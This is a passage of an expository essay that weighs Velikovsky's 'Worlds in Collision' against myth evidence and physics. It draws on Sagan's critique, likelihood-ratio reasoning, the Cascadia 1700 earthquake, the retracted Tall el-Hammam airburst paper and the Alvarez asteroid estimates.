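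The poem fits Exodus less well when read as a whole. Ipuwer also complains that people are throwing the dead into the river, which is a more ordinary reason to call the river blood. He laments that foreigners are entering the Nile delta, whereas in Exodus the foreigners leave. Much of the poem describes the poor growing rich and the rich wearing rags. The Egyptologist Miriam Lichtheim argued that it is a literary treatment of order and chaos, a common Egyptian theme, and doesn't describe a particular historical crisis. Other Egyptologists see memories of real unrest in it. Even if Ipuwer had witnessed the biblical plagues, his poem would be evidence of a disaster in Egypt, not of a comet.

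Velikovsky needed a different myth to connect the disaster with Venus. Athena springs fully grown from the head of Zeus, and since Zeus corresponds to Jupiter, he inferred that the planet Jupiter had ejected the planet Venus. This inference depends on Athena representing Venus. But the Greeks associated the planet with Aphrodite, and Sagan noted that they identified Athena with no celestial body. The ancient author Lucian did not connect Athena with Venus, and Velikovsky wrote that he was "unaware" of the connection. Sagan allowed that there might be a good argument for it, but he could not find one in Velikovsky's book.

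### Other reasons for similar stories

Sagan listed four ways in which separate cultures could share a legend: they saw the same event, the story spread from one to another, human brains tend to produce it, or the resemblance is a coincidence. Velikovsky needed to show that the first was much more likely than the others, but he made little effort to do so. He questioned whether stories had spread, asking how unusual motifs could have reached islands whose inhabitants could not cross the sea. Sagan replied that the inhabitants must have got there somehow, and that Polynesians had sailed thousands of kilometres.

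Stories and songs can also spread quickly. Sagan tells how the physician Carleton Gajdusek taught the Russian song "Otchi chornye" to his hosts in a New Guinea village in 1957. Some years later, in another part of the region, Gajdusek asked some young men for their traditional songs and heard a recognisable version of it. Many of the singers apparently thought it was their own. Such borrowing is a particular problem for the Maya parallel, because the Quiché manuscripts that Brasseur studied date from after the Spanish conquest, when missionaries were already teaching the Maya about Moses.

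Similar myths are weaker evidence of a shared event if cultures borrowed them from one another. Suppose Velikovsky's comet would have doubled the probability that a given culture had a legend of a reddened world. Ten cultures that developed the legend independently would give a likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If nine of them had borrowed it from the tenth, the ratio would be only 2. In a 1974 article quoted on velikovsky.info, the critic James Fitton's first objection was that Velikovsky treated all myths as having independent value.

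Ordinary local disasters can produce similar stories without any borrowing. Velikovsky compared Greek, Mexican and biblical accounts of lava, but volcanoes have erupted in all three regions in historical times, and he did not show that the accounts referred to the same period. Similar calendars can also arise independently, because people everywhere see the same sky. Velikovsky based his claim about the 360-day year on ancient calendars of that length from many countries, which is one of his better parallels because it involves a specific number. Sagan suggested that people had preferred a round figure, especially in Babylonia, where they counted in sixties. Twelve lunar months last about 354 days and the solar year about 365, so people might well have chosen 360 as a convenient number between them.

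Velikovsky called this explanation simplistic and pointed to calendar reforms from Japan to Rome. The reforms show that the old calendars were failing, but a 360-day calendar would fail even if the year had always been 365¼ days long, because it would drift by more than five days a year. Sagan cited the historian of science Otto Neugebauer, who found that Egypt and Mesopotamia kept a simple calendar for administration and a seasonal one for farming.

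A passing comet also seems unlikely to have produced matching stories. Velikovsky thought that comets had taken the shapes of a witch, a mouse, a scorpion and a dragon, and that people in different countries had recognised the same figures. Sagan objected that people see different things in the same inkblot. He had also studied dragon legends and found that the creatures Western writers call dragons differ greatly. If people who saw the same comet would have described it differently, a close match between two legends is, if anything, a sign of borrowing.

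### Choosing the matches

A large body of myth will contain some accidental parallels. Sagan illustrated this with *teo*, apparently the Toltec word for a god, which resembles the first part of "theology" in a way no comet could explain. He thought that "deity" and "theology" shared a root, but linguists trace them to two different ones, so the resemblance between those words is also largely accidental, which strengthens his point.

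A matching legend is weaker evidence when there are more legends to search. Suppose a people has 200 legends and each has a 1 in 100 chance of resembling a particular episode in Exodus by accident. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The likelihood ratio for finding a match somewhere in the collection is therefore at most 1 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.15, which is almost no evidence. A reader who sees only the matching legend will still think it a remarkable coincidence.

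Two versions of Sagan's essay, compared on velikovsky.info, differ on whether coincidence could explain all of Velikovsky's parallels. In 1977 Sagan wrote that he did not believe it could, and in 1979, in an otherwise almost identical passage, that he believed it could. He did not need the stronger 1979 claim, because coincidence can account for some parallels and borrowing or local disasters for others.

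Fitton also complained that Velikovsky used only the material that suited his thesis and had no systematic method. Steven Dutch, a geologist at the University of Wisconsin–Green Bay, writes in *Velikovsky* that a proper study would have required a full list of the cultures examined and the themes in their myths, including the myths that did not fit. That would have taken a great deal of work, but Velikovsky spent ten years on his own research. He said in 1974 that scholars who checked his sources had found no quotations taken out of context. Later that year the physicist Michael Friedlander confronted him with an example. The astronomer R. A. Lyttleton had written that it was "even possible" that the inner planets came from the giant ones, but Velikovsky had quoted him as writing that they "must" have.

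Velikovsky defended the way he chose which parts of ancient texts to believe. Sagan asked why he accepted the biblical story of manna, the food that fell from the sky, but not the detail that a double portion fell on Fridays and none on Saturdays. Velikovsky answered that many peoples remembered food from heaven, such as the ambrosia of the Greeks, and that a near-collision with Venus could have produced it. He rejected the double portion because only the Israelites mentioned it and he saw no plausible physical cause for it.

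This answer is partly sound, since historians also give more weight to a detail that several independent witnesses report, although the independence of these witnesses is in doubt. The appeal to a physical cause is circular, because the stories are supposed to prove the near-collision. If Velikovsky keeps the details that a comet could explain and discards the rest, the remaining details will fit a comet whether or not there was one.

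Sagan asked why nobody had painted the catastrophes, given that people in the American Southwest seem to have painted the supernova of 1054. Velikovsky answered that Maya, Olmec and Toltec art showed almost nothing but battles between planetary gods, with no dynastic or military exploits. He was wrong about the Maya, many of whose monuments record the births and reigns of rulers, as Tatiana Proskouriakoff had shown in 1960. The Toltecs lived more than 1,500 years after the last catastrophe he proposed, so their carvings could at best repeat a tradition.

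### Realigning the dates

If the stories describe one event, they should refer to the same time, but often they do not. Velikovsky cited Indian traditions of world ages ending in catastrophe, but Sagan pointed out that in the sources these ages last billions of years, about a million times too long. Most legends have no date at all. According to the London Review of Books, Velikovsky dealt with this by treating the Hebrew records as the standard and adjusting the other chronologies to match.

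Velikovsky's use of the Ipuwer papyrus shows how large the adjustments were. He thought the poem described the end of Egypt's Middle Kingdom, which Egyptologists place in the eighteenth or seventeenth century BC, but he dated the Exodus to the fifteenth. In *Ages in Chaos* (1952), he therefore moved the end of the Middle Kingdom forward to the Exodus, and moved the start of the New Kingdom, the next great period of Egyptian history, forward by about five centuries.

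This revised chronology removes most of the parallel's value as evidence. Laments over disorder survive from several periods of Egyptian history, and someone free to move Egyptian dates by centuries could match one of them to almost any event in the Bible. The dates then agree because of the revision, so their agreement cannot support it. Velikovsky could also use the revision to dismiss contrary evidence. In the transcript of a 1974 symposium edited by Lynn Rose, a supporter, he sets aside an eclipse that an astronomer had dated to 1375 BC, on the grounds that the record came from the city of Ugarit, whose library he had redated to the ninth century BC.

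Radiocarbon dating offered another way to test Velikovsky's chronology of the New Kingdom, and it supported the conventional chronology instead. In 2010 Christopher Bronk Ramsey and colleagues published dates for more than 200 plant samples from Egyptian objects in museums, such as seeds and baskets linked to particular reigns. The dates place the start of the New Kingdom between 1570 and 1544 BC, some five centuries too early for Velikovsky's chronology.

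### Collective amnesia

If the Earth had stopped turning within the last 3,500 years, people would probably have left plain accounts of it. Velikovsky attributed the lack of such accounts to collective amnesia. He thought that mankind had forgotten the event, as a person may forget a terrible experience.

In *On Mankind in Amnesia*, Velikovsky insisted that the survivors knew what had happened and that the prophet Isaiah, among others, had described it as clearly as anyone could. Later generations kept reading these records but could no longer understand them literally, so they took Isaiah's falling stars and moving mountains for metaphors. This version of the amnesia claim avoids an obvious contradiction, since Velikovsky also said that he had found too much material, not too little.

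Velikovsky drew his psychology from Sigmund Freud, who came to believe that people inherit traces of their ancestors' traumas, and to a lesser degree from Carl Jung's idea of a collective unconscious. Neither provides a workable mechanism, because biologists know of no way for the memory of an event to enter the genes and pass down through a hundred generations. A cultural version, in which people gradually stop taking old texts literally, would avoid this problem. But readers often come to treat old religious stories as symbolic, so a catastrophe isn't needed to explain the change.

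The amnesia theory would be easier to test if it implied a definite pattern, such as clear accounts at first and vaguer ones later. Velikovsky said that knowledge of the catastrophes slowly disappeared, but also that awareness of them grew stronger around the first centuries BC and AD, some 700 years after the last one, when many people expected the world to end. Dutch reports that when critics pointed to the lack of flood legends in Africa, Velikovsky explained it as a "collective scotoma", or blind spot. The theory therefore fits whether or not a people has a flood legend, since a missing legend can be attributed to repression.

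Finding a flood legend and finding none cannot both be evidence for the catastrophe. Suppose that, without amnesia, a people would have an 80% chance of preserving a legend if the catastrophe happened and a 40% chance if it did not. Finding a legend then gives a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 40, or 2, in favour of the catastrophe. Finding none gives 20 ÷ 60, or one-third, which counts against it. Whatever the numbers, the probabilities of finding a legend and of finding none add up to 100%, so if the catastrophe makes a legend more likely, it must make the absence of one less likely.

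If amnesia lowers the chance of a legend from 80% to 40%, finding no legend gives 60 ÷ 60, so the lack of one in Africa no longer counts against Velikovsky. But finding a legend gives 40 ÷ 40, so all the legends he collected stop counting in his favour. With a milder amnesia, those legends would still give him some support, but the missing ones would also count somewhat against him.

Velikovsky also used amnesia to explain his critics, telling an audience in 1974 that mankind's aversion to knowing its past accounted for "the fury of the opposition" to his book. This made the scientists' hostility further evidence that he was right, according to the London Review of Books. But scientists would almost certainly have rejected the book if it was false, since it contradicted the physics they used every day. Their rejection is about equally likely whether he was right or wrong, so it is little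 evidence either way. Their anger still needs explaining, as plenty of bad books are merely ignored, but there are explanations other than amnesia. In his history of the affair, Gordin attributes the anger to American scientists' insecurity about their new authority in the early Cold War.

### When a legend does preserve an event

None of this disqualifies myths as evidence in general. Dutch, a firm critic of Velikovsky, accepts that Native American legends about Crater Lake in Oregon may preserve a memory of the eruption that formed it. But he cautions that people may instead have seen an odd landscape and worked out a clever story to explain it. Such cases need a physical trace that independently shows what happened and when.

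Oral traditions contributed to research on the Cascadia earthquake of 1700. Peoples along the Pacific coast from northern California to Vancouver Island told of the ground shaking and the sea rushing in, sometimes as a battle between Thunderbird and Whale. In one account from Pachena Bay on Vancouver Island, the earthquake came at night and the wave destroyed a village, leaving its people no time to escape. European settlers had no record of such a disaster, and for a long time many geologists doubted that this coast could produce very large earthquakes. In 1985 Thomas Heaton and Parke Snavely suggested, based partly on Native traditions, that a large tsunami might have struck the coast.

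Physical evidence soon followed. Brian Atwater of the US Geological Survey found marsh soils in Washington State buried under tidal mud, in places with a sheet of sand between them. The land had dropped suddenly and a wave had washed over it. Dead cedars still stood in the tidal marshes where the sinking ground had let in salt water. Radiocarbon dating put their deaths within a few decades of 1700, and tree rings later narrowed the range to between summer 1699 and spring 1700.

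Japanese officials and merchants recorded a tsunami in January 1700 that arrived without any earthquake that people could feel. In 1996 Kenji Satake and colleagues calculated how long the wave would have taken to cross the Pacific and concluded that the earthquake had struck Cascadia at about nine in the evening on 26 January 1700, which agrees with the account from Pachena Bay. Some families had counted the generations since the disaster, and their estimates were consistent with 1700.

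The drowned trees and the Japanese records would establish that the earthquake happened even if nobody on the American coast had told a story about it. The stories add details missing from the physical evidence, such as what happened to the people of one village, and they gave geologists a useful hint about where to look. But they could not have dated the earthquake to within a day, and before someone found the buried marshes, a battle between Thunderbird and Whale could have referred to many different things.

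A legend can also draw attention to a weak physical claim. In September 2021 the journal *Scientific Reports* published a paper arguing that an exploding space rock had destroyed Tall el-Hammam, a city near the Dead Sea, about 3,600 years ago. The paper compared the blast to the 1908 Tunguska explosion, which flattened a Siberian forest, and also mentioned Sodom. Christianity Today quoted the paper's remark that Genesis is the only known ancient text that describes what could be the destruction of a city by such an explosion. Within days, readers had opened the paper more than 100,000 times.

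The authors did offer physical traces, including melted pottery and sediment, but other things could have produced them. In *No mineralogic or geochemical evidence of impact at Tall el-Hammam* (2022), Steven Jaret and Scott Harris argued that only certain mineral and chemical signs can identify an impact or airburst, and that the paper had none. According to Retraction Watch's *Sodom comet paper to be retracted two years after editor's note* (2025), critics asked whether ancient smelting could account for the melted material. The authors also had to issue two corrections. In one they admitted "inappropriate" changes to several dozen images, and in the other they replaced a figure that the physicist Mark Boslough said they had mislabelled and misinterpreted.

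The journal retracted the paper on 24 April 2025. When the anthropology magazine SAPIENS withdrew its own article on the subject, it explained that other researchers had found errors that undermined the conclusion that an airburst destroyed the city. The authors disagreed with the retraction. Six of them accepted the points in a critical commentary by Boslough and others but said that none affected their conclusion. The corresponding author, Allen West, told Retraction Watch that they would republish the work with new data.

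The case for an airburst at Tall el-Hammam was already stronger than Velikovsky's case for the comet Venus because it had a dated physical trace, but that trace did not identify the cause. Bronze Age cities burned for many reasons, including war and earthquakes, so a burnt city near the Dead Sea is only weak evidence that the Sodom story recalls an airburst. The retraction does not rule out an explosion over the Jordan valley. A new case for one would need evidence like the shocked quartz at the end-Cretaceous boundary, which an ordinary fire could not have made.

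## Mechanism and consistency with known physics

Velikovsky proposed a mechanism for the events he described. In his account, the comet's dust reddened the Nile, its passage parted the sea and its tail fed the Israelites. But describing a chain of causes is easier than describing one that the laws of physics allow. A hypothesis can be true before anyone has found its mechanism, as continental drift was, and later work may supply what is missing. A conflict with the conservation of energy is more serious, because the hypothesis then contradicts the results of every experiment that has tested that law.

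According to Rose's *The Morning Session*, the astronomer who opened the 1974 symposium on Velikovsky said that most scientists would call Velikovsky's picture impossible because it broke firmly established principles of physics. Velikovsky, the astronomer said, would reply that overwhelming evidence showed the events had happened, whatever trouble they caused for scientists.

Sagan used Comet Kohoutek to explain why some physical objections deserve more weight than others. In the 1970s, astronomers used Newton's laws to predict the comet's path almost exactly, but their prediction of its brightness, which relied on a guess about how fast its ices would evaporate, was badly wrong. By the same reasoning, an objection to Velikovsky based on the laws of motion is much stronger than one based on the chemistry of a planet's surface.

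### How large was the asteroid?

Alvarez and colleagues estimated the size of their asteroid in four ways. They began with the iridium. If s is the amount of iridium on each square centimetre, A the Earth's surface area and f the fraction of iridium in a meteorite, then the mass of meteoritic material is

M = sA ÷ f.

At Gubbio, the surface density of iridium, s, was 8 × 10⁻⁹ grams per square centimetre. The Earth's area is 5.1 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, and the iridium fraction by mass, f, is 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ for carbonaceous chondrites. These rounded figures give a mass of 8.2 × 10¹⁶ grams, slightly more than the 7.4 × 10¹⁶ grams that the team published. The team then assumed that only 22% of the debris had stayed in the stratosphere and spread around the world. Dividing the published mass by 0.22 gives 3.4 × 10¹⁷ grams. At a density of 2.2 grams per cubic centimetre, a sphere of that mass is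 about 6.6 km across. The rounded figures give 6.9 km, so the discrepancy barely changes the estimated diameter.

The Alvarez team also used asteroid counts to estimate the size of the object. Astronomers estimated that about 700 asteroids wider than 1 km cross the Earth's orbit. The number falls roughly as the square of the diameter, so about seven should be wider than 10 km. Each would hit the Earth about once in 200 million years, so one of the seven should hit about every 30 million years. A more careful calculation by the geologist Eugene Shoemaker gave 100 million years. The team chose a diameter of 10 km because that rate roughly matches the fossil record, which shows five great extinctions in 570 million years.

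From the thickness of the clay, the team estimated that the asteroid was 7.5 km in diameter. They assumed that the boundary layer was fallen dust with a mass of 2.5 grams per square centimetre, half of it clay. They also assumed that the asteroid had thrown up 60 times its own mass of rock and that 22% of this rock had reached the stratosphere.

Finally, they estimated how much the dust would darken the sky. They assumed that dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa in Indonesia had dimmed sunlight by about 3%. About 33 times as much dust would then cut the light to 37% of normal, and 1,000 times as much would cut it to about 10⁻¹³ of normal. After allowing for scattered light and slightly less dust, the team arrived at one ten-millionth of normal sunlight, or a tenth of the light of a full moon. This was far darker than necessary to stop photosynthesis, so they could not use it to determine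 the asteroid's size, but a serious mismatch would have forced them to abandon the hypothesis.

The Danish clay contained about ten times as much iridium as the Italian clay, which raised the iridium-based estimate of the asteroid's diameter from 6.6 to 14 km. The team settled on 10 ± 4 km.

The Alvarez team called the four estimates independent, but this is only partly true. The iridium and clay estimates both use the 22% figure from Krakatoa, and the darkness estimate also relies on Krakatoa. The team admitted that a volcanic eruption and an asteroid impact were very different explosions, and used the figure because it was "the only relevant number available". The asteroid count doesn't depend on Krakatoa, but it assumes that impacts also caused the other great extinctions, most of which geologists now attribute to volcanism. The count shows that impacts of the right size are common enough,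 but it does not measure this asteroid.

The diameter estimate is more reliable than its inputs because diameter varies only as the cube root of mass. A tenfold error in the least certain input, the fraction of debris that stayed aloft, changes the diameter by about a factor of two. The iridium estimate of 6.6 km would fall to 4 km if all the debris had stayed aloft and rise to 14 km if only 2.2% had.

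### From dust to starvation

An asteroid 10 km across, arriving at 25 km per second, carries about as much energy as 100 million megatons of TNT. It gets this energy by falling through the Solar System, so the Alvarez team did not need an unknown source of power. They still had to show that the explosion could kill animals on the other side of the world.

Alvarez and colleagues modelled the dust from the impact on Krakatoa. They used estimates that the eruption threw 18 cubic kilometres of material into the air, of which 4 reached the stratosphere. The dust circled the globe and coloured sunsets for two to two and a half years. Measurements of carbon-14 from nuclear tests had also shown that air mixes between the northern and southern hemispheres within about a year. The team inferred that roughly a thousand times as much dust would turn day into night everywhere for several years.

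As the floating algae died, starvation would spread up the ocean's food chain as far as the marine reptiles. On land, plants could grow back from seeds, spores and roots, but large animals could not survive until then. The palaeontologist Dale Russell had found no land vertebrate heavier than about 25 kg that survived the extinction. Smaller animals might have lived on insects and rotting vegetation. The pattern was less clear among animals on shallow sea floors, where some groups died out and others survived, perhaps on food that rivers washed in.

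This part of the argument had some support from scientists who were not arguing for an asteroid impact. At a 1976 meeting in Ottawa, they discussed what would happen if something temporarily cut off sunlight. They seemed to agree that this would explain many features of the extinction, though several puzzles remained.

Later researchers revised many of the details. In 1982 Brian Toon and colleagues calculated that dust grains in such a dense cloud would collide, stick together and fall out within months, not years. Krakatoa had been a misleading comparison, because the haze that lingers after an eruption consists mostly of sulfuric acid droplets formed from volcanic gas. Researchers therefore turned their attention to sulfur. The rocks at Chicxulub included sulfur-bearing minerals that the impact could vaporise, and the resulting droplets would reflect sunlight for years. In 2017 Julia Brugger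 and colleagues simulated this haze and found that the Earth's average surface temperature fell by at least 26°C and took more than 30 years to recover.

Researchers questioned the role of dust and later revived it. In 2002 Kevin Pope argued that the impact had produced far too little very fine dust to stop photosynthesis. In 2017 Charles Bardeen and colleagues modelled soot from worldwide fires and found that it could have kept the surface too dark for photosynthesis for more than a year. In 2023 Cem Berk Senel and colleagues measured grains from a boundary deposit in North Dakota and concluded that fine rock dust could have stayed in the atmosphere for up to 15 years and stopped photosynthesis for nearly two.

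The models still differ on how much each material contributed, partly because nobody knows exactly how much soot and sulfur reached the stratosphere. But all the revised models still produce darkness and cold, and in the plankton simulation by Ying and colleagues, darkness again caused most of the deaths. The Alvarez team had guessed some quantities badly, and researchers could correct them because each quantity was part of a known process that they could measure or simulate.

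### Throwing Venus out of Jupiter

Velikovsky's chain begins with Jupiter expelling Venus. Sagan worked out the least energy this would take. Venus has a mass m of about 5 × 10²⁷ grams, and a body must leave Jupiter at a speed v of about 60 km per second, or 6 × 10⁶ cm per second, to escape its gravity. Its energy of motion is then

½mv² = ½ × (5 × 10²⁷) × (6 × 10⁶)² ≈ 10⁴¹ erg.

To eject Venus, Jupiter would have had to give it about as much energy as the Sun radiates in a year, all in one event. That is nearly 30 billion times the energy of the Alvarez asteroid's impact. Velikovsky thought a collision with another giant planet might have been responsible. He promised a sequel explaining such matters but never published it.

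Venus would also have had to leave Jupiter at about the right speed. It would have fallen back at less than 60 km per second and, by Sagan's calculation, left the Solar System at more than about 63. Sagan ignored Jupiter's own motion around the Sun. Including it raises the upper limit to about 67 km per second for a body thrown directly backwards, but that is still a narrow range for an explosion to hit by luck.

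A collision violent enough to throw out a planet would also have thrown out a lot of rubble. In ordinary collisions, pieces a tenth as large are a hundred to a thousand times as common. If planets were wandering through the solar system only 3,000 years ago, many smaller bodies should still be crossing Earth's orbit and often hitting Earth, but astronomers do not see that many. Velikovsky also did not explain why Venus, if it came from Jupiter, has an atmosphere made almost entirely of carbon dioxide when Jupiter consists mainly of hydrogen and helium.

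Sagan's calculation about manna is less convincing. He worked out how much food the Israelites would have eaten in 40 years and assumed that it fell evenly over the whole Earth and throughout the inner Solar System. On that assumption, the comet would have shed more manna than the mass of Venus. This is a problem for anyone who takes every detail of the biblical account literally, but Velikovsky could have replied that the fall was patchy or brief. He could not have answered the objection about the energy of ejection in this way, because that energy depends only on the mass of Venus and the gravity of Jupiter.

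### Stopping the Earth

Sagan showed that the Earth could have stopped turning without everything loose flying off it, contrary to what critics often said. The ground at the equator moves at 0.46 km per second. If it slowed at one-hundredth of the acceleration of gravity, it would stop in 4,600 seconds, a little over an hour, and hardly anyone would feel it. The Earth would not have melted either, although Clarence Darrow suggested it would when he questioned William Jennings Bryan at the Scopes trial in 1925.

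Stopping the Earth's rotation would turn its energy into heat. The Earth's spin stores about 2 × 10³⁶ erg, or 3.6 × 10⁸ erg for each gram of the planet. Melting a gram of rock already at its melting point takes more than ten times as much. A typical rock warms by one degree for every 8 × 10⁶ erg per gram, so stopping the Earth would heat it by about 45°C on average. Sagan estimated about 100°C for stopping it and starting it again within a day. He concluded that the oceans would have reached the boiling point and pointed out that Velikovsky's ancient sources seemed not to mention this.

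Shulamit Kogan of the Technion in Haifa, Velikovsky's daughter, answered in a letter printed in Physics Today's *Sagan versus Velikovsky* (1980). She pointed out that *Worlds in Collision* has a section called "Boiling Earth and Seas", so Sagan's joke was unfair. She also argued that the temperature rise should be much lower because melting ice and evaporating water would absorb heat. But evaporating the entire ocean would use less than 1% of the heat in Sagan's calculation. If the seas had boiled everywhere, almost nothing in them would have survived.

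Restarting the Earth's rotation is harder to explain than stopping it. Angular momentum, the quantity of spin in a body, cannot appear from nothing. Something outside the Earth would have had to remove it all and then restore almost the same amount to return the day to about 24 hours. A passing comet would have had little time to do either, because the turning force of its tides falls as the sixth power of the distance. Almost all the effect would come at the closest approach, which lasts less than ten minutes. Sagan thought the chance of cancelling the spin exactly was tiny, and the chance of a later encounter restoring it "tiny squared".

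Late in *Worlds in Collision*, Velikovsky suggested that the Earth might instead have kept spinning while its axis swung towards the Sun. This would avoid having to stop and restart the spin, but it raises other mechanical problems. It also weakens his evidence from myths. He had stressed that Old World peoples told of a long day and American peoples of a long night, but Sagan could not see how a tilted axis would explain the long night.

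### A nearly circular orbit

Velikovsky's comet travelled on a long, narrow path that carried it from Jupiter's distance to well inside the Earth's orbit. Venus, which he said the comet became, now follows one of the most nearly circular orbits in the Solar System. Velikovsky allowed about eight centuries for the orbit to change this much. Sagan wrote that mathematicians had not completely solved the problem of three bodies attracting one another, so the odds against such a change were large but not absolutely overwhelming.

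The energy Venus would have had to lose makes the objection stronger than Sagan claimed. A body whose orbit reaches Jupiter has about 4.5 × 10¹² erg per gram more orbital energy than one that circles the Sun at Venus's distance. In a 1969 article, Velikovsky proposed that Venus lost this excess through tidal friction. Each time the young planet passed the Sun, the Sun's gravity would flex it and turn some of its motion into heat, gradually making its orbit rounder. Tidal friction does make orbits rounder, but the heat in this case would be more than ten times the energy needed to overcome Venus's gravity and tear the planet apart. To radiate that heat away in eight centuries, Venus would have had to stay hotter than the Sun's surface the whole time.

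Venus could instead have passed the energy to another planet during a close encounter. If the Earth had absorbed it, the Earth's average distance from the Sun would now be about six times what it is. Mars is much smaller and could have absorbed even less. Jupiter is large enough, but a comet that kept returning to Jupiter would probably have been flung out of the Solar System.

Velikovsky also appealed to electric and magnetic forces, without calculating how strong they would need to be. Sagan made a rough estimate by asking when the energy in a magnetic field would match the comet's energy of motion. For a field B, a density ρ and a speed v, the condition is

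B² ÷ 8π ≈ ½ρv².

A density of 5 grams per cubic centimetre and a speed of 25 km per second give a magnetic field strength, B, of more than 10 million gauss. The Earth's field is about half a gauss, and the field between the planets is about one hundred-thousandth of a gauss. Lava that cooled near such a strong field would still carry a record of it, but geologists have found no such record.

This calculation assumes a single violent encounter, and a weaker force could have the same effect over a longer time. But even a push lasting the full eight centuries would need a field of some 3,000 gauss all along the comet's path, hundreds of millions of times stronger than the actual field. Spaceflight has also tested Newton's laws between the planets. Engineers put the Viking spacecraft within 100 km of their intended orbits around Mars without allowing for any mysterious electromagnetic force.

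### Sagan's odds against the collisions

Sagan's most famous number was his worst. He imagined the comet sweeping out a tunnel through the inner Solar System until it hit a planet. If there are n planets in each unit of space, each presenting a target of area σ, and the comet moves at speed v, then the average time before a collision is

T = 1 ÷ (nσv).

Sagan's inputs give an average of about 30 million years between encounters, or one chance in 30,000 per millennium. Velikovsky needed five or six encounters, so Sagan raised this chance to the fifth power and got 4.1 × 10⁻²³. For six encounters he printed 7.3 × 10⁻²⁸, which is an arithmetic error, since his method gives 1.4 × 10⁻²⁷.

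Sagan's larger mistake was to calculate the chance of a physical impact when Velikovsky had described near misses. Sagan knew the difference, and his appendix explains that a comet is N² times as likely to pass within N Earth radii of the Earth's centre as to hit the planet. He kept the lower figure partly because the book was called *Worlds in Collision* and partly because it mentioned seas piled 1,600 miles high, which would require the two planets to almost touch. Kogan replied that Velikovsky had quoted the 1,600 miles from a Jewish legend and had explained the number as a way of describing something tremendous.

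Kogan then applied Sagan's N² rule, together with a factor of three from a more exact formula that Sagan had given but not used. Her chances of one encounter per millennium are much higher:

| Distance of the pass | Share of the Moon's distance | Chance per millennium |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Earth radii | 1/6 | 1 in 100 |
| 30 Earth radii | 1/2 | 1 in 11 |
| 50 Earth radii | 5/6 | 1 in 4 |

She thought the greater distances were the relevant ones because Velikovsky's tides were only a few miles high. She relied on a loose remark of Sagan's about tides and went too far. If the ocean had time to respond fully, Venus would raise a tide of about 8 km at 10 Earth radii, but only about 300 metres at 30 and 60 metres at 50. Tides miles high therefore require a pass at around 10 radii, and she put the chance of that at 1 in 100. Five independent passes at that distance would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰,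 which is still very low but more than a trillion times Sagan's figure.

Sagan was also wrong to treat the encounters as independent. In a 1979 review quoted on velikovsky.info, the astronomer Robert Jastrow admired Sagan's chapter but sided with Velikovsky on this point. When two bodies orbiting the Sun meet, their orbits cross where they met, so they are more likely to meet there again. Jastrow wrote that Sagan's calculation in effect ignored the law of gravity.

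Nobody in the exchange worked out how large this effect would be. The probability would be about 1 in 100 if one pass made all the others certain, and 10⁻¹⁰ if it made no difference. The true figure lies between these, so the number of encounters alone does not rule out Velikovsky's story. All these figures are for a planet-sized comet already in the inner Solar System, and don't account for how it got there.

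### The heat of Venus

Velikovsky's supporters often cited the high temperature of Venus as a prediction that came true. The temperature supports his theory only if a planet heated 3,500 years ago could still be this hot.

Sagan also erred in calculating that Venus, if heated by a close pass of the Sun, should now be at 79 K, about −194°C. Leroy Ellenberger, an editor of the pro-Velikovsky journal *Kronos* who later became a critic, explained the error in *More on Velikovsky* (Physics Today, 1981). Sagan had found only the temperature at which Venus would radiate as much heat in 3,500 years as it would in 50 minutes at 6,000 K. A cooling calculation must include the planet's mass, surface area and specific heat (the energy needed to warm one gram by one degree).

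Jean Piquette supplied such a calculation in June 1982, on a letters page that opens with *What happened to Einstein's papers?*. He calculated how long Venus, starting at 500 K, would take to reach its present 750 K at the surface of the Sun. With the highest specific heat he thought possible, it would take 51 years, far longer than a comet spends near the Sun. With a specific heat one-twentieth as large, it would take two and a half years, but Venus would have cooled to about 550 K by now. Piquette concluded that no specific heat would work, because a planet that heats up quickly also cools down quickly.

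Kogan answered that 500 K was an arbitrary starting point. Velikovsky had listed several sources of heat, beginning with the violent expulsion from Jupiter, and a Venus that started much hotter would not need the Sun to warm it. Piquette had argued that the expulsion would add little heat because Venus could cross Jupiter in less than 14 minutes, and he said Sagan had not proved his assumption that a tenth of the energy would become heat. But on Sagan's figures, even a hundredth would be enough to melt rock. Kogan's reply is therefore fair, because Piquette ruled out the Sun as the main source of heat but not a Venus that started hot.

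A better objection to leftover heat is that if Venus were still losing a large store of it, the planet should radiate much more energy than it absorbs from the Sun. Sagan pointed out that its cloud tops are at about 240 K, as they should be if Venus radiates only as much energy as it absorbs. Ellenberger suggested that Venus might be cooling by about 0.01 K a year, too slowly for spacecraft to detect. But if the whole planet were cooling at that rate, it would give off about twelve times as much heat as it does.

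The usual explanation for Venus's heat is the greenhouse effect, in which carbon dioxide lets sunlight in and traps heat. John Moore reported that at the high pressures on Venus, carbon dioxide also absorbs wavelengths it lets through at lower pressures, and that this was enough to keep the surface near its observed temperature. Kogan objected that the Pioneer Venus probes had measured more energy rising through the lower atmosphere than entering it as sunlight. This discrepancy was a puzzle in 1982, but researchers later traced much of it to instrument errors.

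### From odds to traces

The physicist C. J. Ransom, another of Velikovsky's defenders, conceded in a 1978 letter to Physics Today that Sagan's failure to refute the theory did not make it correct. David Morrison, an astronomer and critic of Velikovsky, conceded in 1981 that Sagan's odds might be "very wrong" but thought they were irrelevant, because Velikovsky claimed that the encounters had actually happened, at known dates. Morrison said that there were no eruptions, disturbed tree rings, flooded coasts or craters from those times, as there should have been if Velikovsky were right.

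Kogan agreed that the question was whether the events had happened, not how likely they were. But likelihood still matters, because a less likely event needs stronger evidence. As evidence, she offered Velikovsky's later book *Earth in Upheaval*, which cites the geologist Reginald Daly's view that sea level dropped by 18 to 20 feet worldwide some 3,000 to 4,000 years ago. Even if Daly was right, ice sheets and movements of the sea floor also change sea level, so the drop would not indicate that a planet was responsible.

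Robert Newton of Johns Hopkins University found a more exact test in one of Velikovsky's own sources. Velikovsky dated the last encounter with Mars to 23 March 687 BC, based on a "rain of stars" recorded in the Chinese *Annals of Lu*, and thought the encounter had shortened the month from 36 days to about 29½. The same annals record 34 solar eclipses, and 32 of them match modern calculations, including one in 709 BC, before the supposed encounter. A solar eclipse requires the Moon to be in exactly the right place, so calculations based on today's month would not match the 709 BC eclipse if the month had been much longer then. Newton concluded that the month could not have changed by more than about 15 seconds, whereas Velikovsky's account required a change of about 560,000 seconds.

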